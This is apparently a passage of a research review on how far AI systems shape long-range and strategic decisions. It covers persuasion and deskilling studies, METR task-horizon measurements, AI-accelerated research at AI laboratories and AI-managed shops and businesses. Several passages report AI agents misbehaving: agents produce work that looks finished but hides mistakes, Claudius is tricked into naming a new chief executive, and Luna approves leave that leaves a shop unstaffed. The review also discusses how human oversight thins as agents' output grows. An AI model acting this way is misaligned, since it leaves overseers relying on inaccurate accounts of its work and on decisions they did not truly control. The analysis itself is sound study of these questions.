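Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

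This is less reassuring about AI advisers on strategy. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to bring up economic policy, which many people seldom do. A chief executive who asks an adviser whether to buy a competitor has already raised the subject, and may spend hours discussing it. That conversation would be about as long and focused as the open one, but the executive might mistake it for neutral analysis and be less on guard.

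Persuading executives to change a company's strategy is also harder than changing someone's political opinion, because executives usually know their business well, other people challenge their plans, and they may lose their jobs if a plan fails. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk experienced managers into a decision against their interests. The experiments do show that reading and replying to an AI's arguments doesn't by itself protect people's judgment.

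### Losing the ability to disagree

People who rely on AI may also become less able to judge it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages don't cover lasting effects on learning and skill, and cite a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others on high school mathematics. Nearly a thousand students practiced with an ordinary version of GPT-4, with a version designed as a tutor, or without AI. The ordinary version improved practice scores by 48 percent, but when the students who had used it took an exam without AI, they scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI.

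The students were learning a new skill, so the result applies more directly to future leaders than to present ones. It fits Catalini and colleagues' concern about junior employees who no longer do routine work. An experienced executive already has the judgment that people develop through such work and might lose it slowly or not at all.

Evidence about experienced adults is more limited. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, Anthropic followed 2,000 users of its Claude models for six months and found that their sense of their own capabilities fell slightly, especially among young adults. But the study had no comparison group, and people's opinion of their abilities can fall while the abilities stay the same. For example, someone who works with a very capable AI every day may start comparing themselves with it.

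Dependence can also make loss of skill harder to measure. METR tried to repeat an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who rely on AI most may therefore be missing from tests of how well they would manage without it, though the refusals don't prove that these developers had become worse programmers.

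### Keeping people able to decide

The mathematics experiment also tested a remedy, a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided simply handing over the answer. It raised practice scores by 127 percent, more than the ordinary version, and largely removed the harm on the later exam. An AI adviser for executives could similarly ask what would have to be true for a plan to succeed before offering its own assessment. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher knows the right answer to a mathematics problem and can design hints that lead to it.

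Managers can also write down their own options before they consult an AI. In the example with eight strategies, this would stop the AI from removing a manager's favorite by leaving it out. But it wouldn't be enough to prevent overconfidence. The executives in the Nvidia experiment all committed to a forecast before they consulted ChatGPT, and it still changed their minds. Discussion with colleagues helped more, and a company could require it after the AI gives its advice.

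Warning people may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from teaching people about AI. Limiting how much the adviser can write is another option. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, coached experts did as well as an AI limited to human speed and length, so part of the AI's persuasive power seems to come from how much and how quickly it can write. A board could ask for a two-page recommendation and have its own staff check each claim, although it would lose some useful detail.

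Leaders could also keep their skills by making some decisions without AI. This works well for tasks with quick feedback, such as reading X-rays, where a doctor can do a hundred cases and then check the answers. But a chief executive who makes four major decisions a year, one of them unaided, gets one practice case a year and may wait five years to learn how it turned out. A simulated company like NovaMind could provide feedback much sooner, as long as what works in its market also works in a real one.

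## Measurements of AI in real work

Barak and Edelman propose a division of labor in which people hand some work to AI and keep some decisions for themselves. Two kinds of measurement help locate the boundary between them. METR times people on a set of tasks and counts how many of those tasks AI can finish, and AI laboratories track what their own staff delegate to AI.

### How METR measures a task horizon

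METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
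4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, because it demands more reliability.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at a third of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 2 hours, and its 99 percent horizon is about 5 minutes.

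The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs or how far ahead it plans. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

METR measures AI time horizons using tasks that a program can score, so its measurements leave out work such as writing a company's five-year plan, even if a consultant could write the plan in a week.

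### From minutes to a work week

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and measured faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

By then the best models were becoming too good for the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 could do 4-minute tasks in 2023 and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher.

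*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50 percent success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's two estimates from January. Growth therefore remains very fast, at roughly tenfold a year, but has not clearly sped up.

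The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in such estimates, as large as the usual difference between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours might be 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

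METR's method may also understate time horizons, because it ignores people who tried a task and failed. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Another possible bias is harder to check and could affect the trend. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, those tasks also look too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests.

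### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's update to its time horizon plot, AI models did worse on tasks where success was harder to define. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

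Press accounts of the evaluation-design results seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements can both be true if an evaluation can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. In that case, models have improved a great deal in a year but still don't design evaluations that experts want.

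These tasks help show whether AI is weak at strategy because long-range decisions have chaotic and distant consequences or because of how models are trained. Barak and Edelman would count designing an evaluation as short-horizon work, since an expert can read a proposed one in an afternoon. Chaos and distant consequences therefore can't explain why models do it badly, and training is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply where people have to judge the result.

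AI may be weak at strategy because strategic work is hard to score, in which case the weakness could shrink as developers find better ways to score it. Better scoring won't help much if the cause is that nobody can foresee how rivals and customers will react. Both causes probably contribute, since a strategy is hard to score partly because its results arrive late.

### How well the tests match real work

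In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic, a limitation METR had acknowledged. The original tasks involved no other agents, rarely required conserving a limited resource, and seldom penalized mistakes. Competitors, tight budgets and costly mistakes are much of what makes company strategy difficult, so the objection to the tasks is especially strong against using the measure to predict when AI will be able to run companies.

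Automatic scoring also makes AI's work look better than it is. In a METR study described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to software projects they maintained. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, sometimes because the code didn't fix the problem. They approved only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted for this inconsistency. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when software scored the work and about 8 minutes when the developers did.

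Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's tests with work inside AI companies. Agents succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project. Someone who knows the project may do the same task up to ten times faster, which could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of 3 or 4. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be more serious than a constant gap, because a constant factor of 33 is only about 18 months of growth if horizons double every 3.6 months.

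OpenAI has published success rates that allow a rough check:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose the typical tasks in the two rows take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A METR-style curve fitted to the March figures then reaches a 50 percent success rate at about 50 minutes, and one fitted to the October figures reaches it at about 2.2 hours. The horizon for real work at OpenAI would then have doubled in about five months, which is slower than on METR's tests but still fast. The comparison depends on which tasks people give the agents, and if researchers assign harder ones as agents improve, the success rates understate the progress.

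The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the task lengths in the table, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew slowly. Someone who can't check an agent's work needs it to be reliable, so slow growth in the 80 percent horizon keeps people involved even while the 50 percent horizon rises.

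People can also have an advantage where feedback is quick. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper up to that budget, after which the person is. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each attempt takes only a couple of minutes on standard hardware.

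People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively. The contest's maintainer thought most of the AI's ideas were usable but many weren't very original. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, people's advantage here came from having better ideas once the easy ones had run out, and can't have come from foresight over years.

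### Faster research at Anthropic

AI laboratories are the best-observed case of people directing AI, since their staff use the strongest models and have good reason to delegate. They are unrepresentative of other organizations in one respect, because much of their work is programming, which suits AI unusually well.

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

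METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but without them, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the cause.

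The remaining evidence can be read in other ways. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-time jump in scores. If he is right to adjust for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points and noted that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks.

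Anthropic's researchers remained in control as AI took on more of the company's research. METR found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

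Yet a twelvefold gain on some work can produce only about a doubling overall. If AI made half of the research process 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would run 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8 times, as fast. The unchanged half might include people deciding what to try, or it might be time spent waiting for training runs to finish. The company would gain much by taking people out of the process only in the first case.

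### Who steers the work

At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The figure counts a programmer who designs a change the same as one who types a single correction, so it can't show how much of the direction came from people.

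In OpenAI's data, agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of tasks that involve launching them. They are weak at planning experiments and judging research, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

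People also supplied most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Those on pretraining, the first stage, had developed some ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

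However, each hour of agent work is getting less human supervision. iXBT also reports that the agents' daily work per researcher rose from the equivalent of 0.5 eight-hour days to 5.7. At the higher level, a researcher who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have about 10 minutes for each hour of agent work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. People who set the goals and read only the results can still be in charge, but they depend more on the agents' own accounts of what happened.

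### Better judgment or a moving boundary

People may still direct research at these laboratories because their judgment is better than AI's. OpenAI's staff think so, and the results on evaluation design and the model-training contest are consistent with that view. Researchers aren't neutral about their own value, but METR's staff and the software maintainers were assessing AI's work, not comparing it with their own.

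Another possibility is that AI is taking over longer and less well-defined work but does not yet choose the direction. The share of research that Claude does from start to finish rose from almost nothing to a quarter within a year, and ratings of AI-designed evaluations improved over a similar period. One OpenAI researcher believed they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention but wasn't at all sure this would last.

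The moving boundary seems the better explanation for research. People have better judgment for now, but nothing in the data suggests that their advantage is stable. It can also become less valuable when experiments are easy to run, because people can try every idea instead of having to know which one to try. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked.

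This is a much weaker reason to expect AI to take over long-range strategy. A laboratory can learn within weeks whether a training method works and can run many trials at once, which a company can't do with its strategy. AI could take over research direction without getting any better at planning among competitors.

People still direct the AI laboratories, but this doesn't show that people with AI tools do as well as AI directing itself, because no laboratory has published a comparison. A laboratory could give a group of researchers with AI tools and a group of autonomous agents the same computing budget, let each group choose its own experiments for three months, and compare the resulting models. Even that test would not cover the biggest decisions at these companies. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, while his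 own company was developing AI about twice as fast as before. No benchmark can measure whether that decision was right, and the answer may not be clear for years.

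## Surveys and cases of AI in strategic decisions

In the best survey so far, most senior executives outside AI laboratories used AI only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

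### How executives use AI

Executives vary widely around this average. The first two columns of the table come from a breakdown of the same survey in Fortune (2026). The third is a rough estimate that assumes executives in the second row average half an hour a week and those in the third row average two and a half hours.

| AI use per week | Share of executives | Estimated share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
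| None | 28% | 0% |
| Less than an hour | about 41% | 14% |
| One to five hours | 24% | 40% |
| More than five hours | 7% | 46% |

On these assumptions, the heaviest users must average about ten hours a week. A small minority of executives may therefore consult AI as often as they would a close human adviser, while most barely use it.

However, the time executives spend using AI is a poor measure of its influence on strategy. A chief executive might spend five hours a week having AI shorten emails, or one hour a year asking it whether to buy a rival, and only the second would affect the company's strategy. Nobody seems to have published a representative count of how many executives follow AI's recommendations on strategy or let it decide. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Ransbotham and others in which 76 percent of executives saw AI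 agents more as coworkers than as tools, but people can see an AI as a coworker and still make every decision themselves.

Individual leaders mostly describe AI as an adviser. The consultancy BCG reviewed public examples involving 15 well-known chief executives over two years. The executives described using AI to learn unfamiliar subjects, prepare for important conversations, challenge their plans and draft letters to shareholders. Some asked it to assign probabilities or to point out risks that human advisers might be too polite to raise. But the executives chose what to disclose, and they have good reasons to appear both up to date and in charge.

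Even a frank executive could underestimate AI's role. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still choose between options that a subordinate produced with one, and would correctly report not using AI. People also can't easily tell how much an adviser's framing changed their minds, and outsiders find it even harder to judge. Korn Ferry's *Is AI or the CEO Making Decisions?* reports that boards struggle to determine whether AI is informing a chief executive's decisions or indirectly making them. This difficulty is real, although Korn Ferry has an interest in the problem because it sells advice to boards.

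### Chief executives and their boards

A board of directors advises a company's chief executive and can dismiss them. Ferreira and Li argue that AI upsets the balance between these two roles. A chief executive who asks the directors for help with an acquisition benefits from their experience but reveals that the problem was too hard to solve alone, which makes dismissal more likely. If AI can help in private, the chief executive has less reason to ask, and the directors learn less about how the company makes its decisions.

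In Ferreira and Li's mathematical model, each deal has a difficulty x and the chief executive has a level of knowledge z. Both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief executive assesses the deal correctly if x ≤ z, which happens half the time. An AI working alone assesses it correctly if

x ≤ √κ

Here κ is the share of the chief executive's failures that the AI can solve. If κ is 0.25, the share of deals that neither the chief executive nor the AI can assess correctly falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. If κ is 0.64, that share falls to 18 percent, and the chief executive needs the board much less often.

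To keep the chief executive talking to the board, shareholders have to make asking for help less risky, so they choose a less independent board that is slower to dismiss the chief executive. As a result, the company keeps weak leaders for longer. It can also pay the chief executive less because the job is more secure, which leaves the chief executive no better off. The company loses value when AI replaces the board's advice. If AI mainly makes the chief executive more skilled, the gain can outweigh the loss, but oversight still weakens.

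Directors can use AI too, but in the model this fully restores oversight only if AI improves directors' abilities more than the chief executive's. In an essay for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira says this is unlikely because chief executives work with AI daily while most independent directors serve part-time.

So far the evidence covers only the first step of this argument. Ferreira and Li cite surveys showing that top executives' adoption of AI rose by more than 50 percent in 2025 and that chief executives use it more often than other executives. Neither finding shows that chief executives now consult their directors less. If the theory is right, companies whose leaders adopted AI early should eventually have less independent boards, and their chief executives should be dismissed less often and paid less. Researchers could test these predictions.

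The model also assumes that a chief executive's use of AI is private and that the company can't prevent it. A board could make this use less private by requiring the chief executive to submit the AI's analysis with every major proposal. Directors might then see more of the reasoning than they did before. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes the optimistic case that AI could finally let boards exercise informed and independent oversight.

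Barak and Edelman expected boards to be wary of an AI chief executive. But a board that sees little of how its human chief executive makes decisions may not notice if an AI is making them instead.

Company law in Delaware, the UK and Germany requires human board members. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, which excludes machines and other companies. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires every member of the management board, which runs the company, to be a natural person.

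These rules determine who can be a director, but a human director can still vote for a plan that an AI devised. The UK act also requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director who approved every AI recommendation without reading it might breach that duty, but someone would have to discover the breach and prove it.

### AI-run shops

A few companies have openly put AI in charge of small businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulations, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the experiment, called Project Vend, lasted about a month.

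The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. Claudius failed at everyday management, before any long-range strategy could matter.

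Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. By December, the business rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic had also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets for Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, and decided whether to grant requests to treat customers leniently. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

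Anthropic concluded that Cash hadn't helped much and might have been a hindrance, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Better tools helped more, as did fixed procedures such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

People kept control of purchases because Claudius could not pay for anything without going through them. They also delivered the goods and stopped or reversed some of the agents' bad decisions. Cash and Claudius were ready to make a contract to buy and sell onions at a price fixed months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When staff tricked Claudius into announcing that one of them was its new chief executive, the organizers had to put Cash back in charge.

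Andon Labs gave its next agent more authority. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop for $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000. Luna chose the products and hired the staff, but the staff are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

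In April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, as "reportedly profitable". After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent accounts for $30,000 of that. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and employees had arrived late 27 times without consequences. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), Luna later dismissed a worker for repeated lateness, though people took part in the final decision.

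Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 18, 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

New shops and cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs had no human-run branches for comparison. Business Today also describes the café as hard to find, so a human manager might have struggled too. These trials are limited tests of strategy because people made the decisions with the longest consequences. At the San Francisco shop, the founders chose a retail business, committed to the lease and set the starting budget before Luna took over.

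### Skyfall's AI chief executive

The startup Skyfall AI put its AI agents in charge of businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and double that company's revenue within six months. By November 9 it had bought three businesses and put them under Steve, a network of AI agents that it calls the world's first AI chief executive.

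Stanciuc (2026) reports mixed results in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. One business's monthly revenue rose 127.7 percent, while another's was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. According to Skyfall AI, the second had been declining for five years, so holding it nearly steady may count as an improvement. Steve-001 had run these two for just over two months and the third for a week.

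All of these figures come from Skyfall. They cover revenue, not profit, so the growth may have cost more than it earned. Skyfall measured the first business's growth over a full quarter, which may include some weeks before Steve took over. We don't know what a person with the same tools and budget would have achieved. In an earlier Skyfall test set in a simulated amusement park, human players did several times better than the leading AI agents.

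A human owner sets each business's direction and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a program checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers, then does one of four things:

1. It lets the action go ahead.
2. It lets the action go ahead and notifies the owner.
3. It asks the owner for approval.
4. It blocks the action.

For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. Although Steve is called a chief executive, this arrangement is close to the division of labor that Barak and Edelman proposed. Like the subscriber-growth loop described earlier, Steve pursues business goals by forecasting results, comparing the forecasts with what happens and revising its plan.

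The owner's control depends on where the limits are. An owner who approves 50 requests a week and never refuses one may reasonably decide to raise the limits. Skyfall says the program uses some rules that the owner sets and others that the system learns over time. The owner remains in charge of permissions, but a system that learned from a long record of approvals might ask less often without the owner deciding that it should.

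UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) objects that such a small business has too little organizational structure to test leadership. It has no layers of managers who might misunderstand or quietly ignore a decision. The test therefore leaves out winning people's agreement, the part of the job where human strategists had an advantage in Gans's model. If Skyfall succeeds, it will show that AI can run a small online business, which would still be commercially important.

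### Promises of human control

Governments also make long-range decisions, and military rivalry gives them a strong reason to make some decisions quickly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

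China's account describes a commitment that covers AI in general, while Bessent's covers only military decisions. Bessent's version is also weaker in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

Suppose an AI reads the intelligence, selects 200 targets and recommends attacking within ten minutes, before the targets move. An officer who reviews all of them has three seconds for each. The officer can refuse, but the only information available in time comes from the system that made the recommendation. This arrangement would satisfy Bessent's version of the promise, and arguably China's too, since no attack happens without the officer's approval.

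More time to decide doesn't solve the problem if AI also does the staff work. A defense minister may have a year to decide which warships to build for the next two decades. If AI forecasts the rival's fleet and drafts the three designs that the minister compares, it can affect the outcome by leaving out a fourth design. It also isn't clear that a promise about military decisions applies to budgets and shipbuilding.

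The United States and China had earlier made a narrower commitment. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The written commitment does not specify who prepares the options or how long a president has to consider them.

A more demanding agreement could set a minimum time for review and require human staff to prepare at least one option without AI. Both requirements would slow a government down in a crisis. Each side would also struggle to check the other's compliance, because the evidence would be inside the other's command centers.

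### Competition and delegation

Nobody appears to have measured whether delegation of strategy to AI has risen fastest where rivalry or speed is greatest. The closest evidence covers AI use in general. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the four-country survey, reports that larger and more productive firms are more likely to use AI. Competition may have pushed them to, but large firms also have more money and technical staff. Using AI also doesn't mean that a firm has delegated its strategy, since it may use AI only for tasks such as writing advertisements.

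Some chief executives report pressure from their boards. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* describes a BCG survey in which most chief executives thought their boards were moving too fast. The survey has no breakdown by industry, so it can't show whether boards push harder where competition is stronger. It also concerns company-wide adoption of AI, not whether chief executives delegate their own decisions to it.

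Anthropic, Andon Labs and Skyfall put AI in charge to learn what it could do, not because a rival had done so first, so their trials don't show whether companies do this to keep up with competitors. According to Business Today, Andon Labs considers it an illusion that people will stay in the loop once AI is used at scale. Andon Labs' own shop and café have so far given competitors little reason to copy them.

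A survey could measure the effect of competition fairly easily. Researchers could ask executives who drew up the options for their company's last major decision, whether an AI recommended one, and whether the company adopted it unchanged. They could then compare industries with few and many rivals, or with slow and fast product cycles. If 10 percent of executives in one group and 15 percent in the other reported adopting an AI's recommendation unchanged, a survey of about 680 executives in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues was more than four times the size of both groups combined.

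The answers would still be self-reports. Some companies could get a better record by having executives write down their preferred option before anyone consults an AI, then comparing it with the final decision. If executives changed their minds more often in the most competitive industries, and usually toward the AI's recommendation, that would be direct evidence of the drift Kulveit and colleagues predict.
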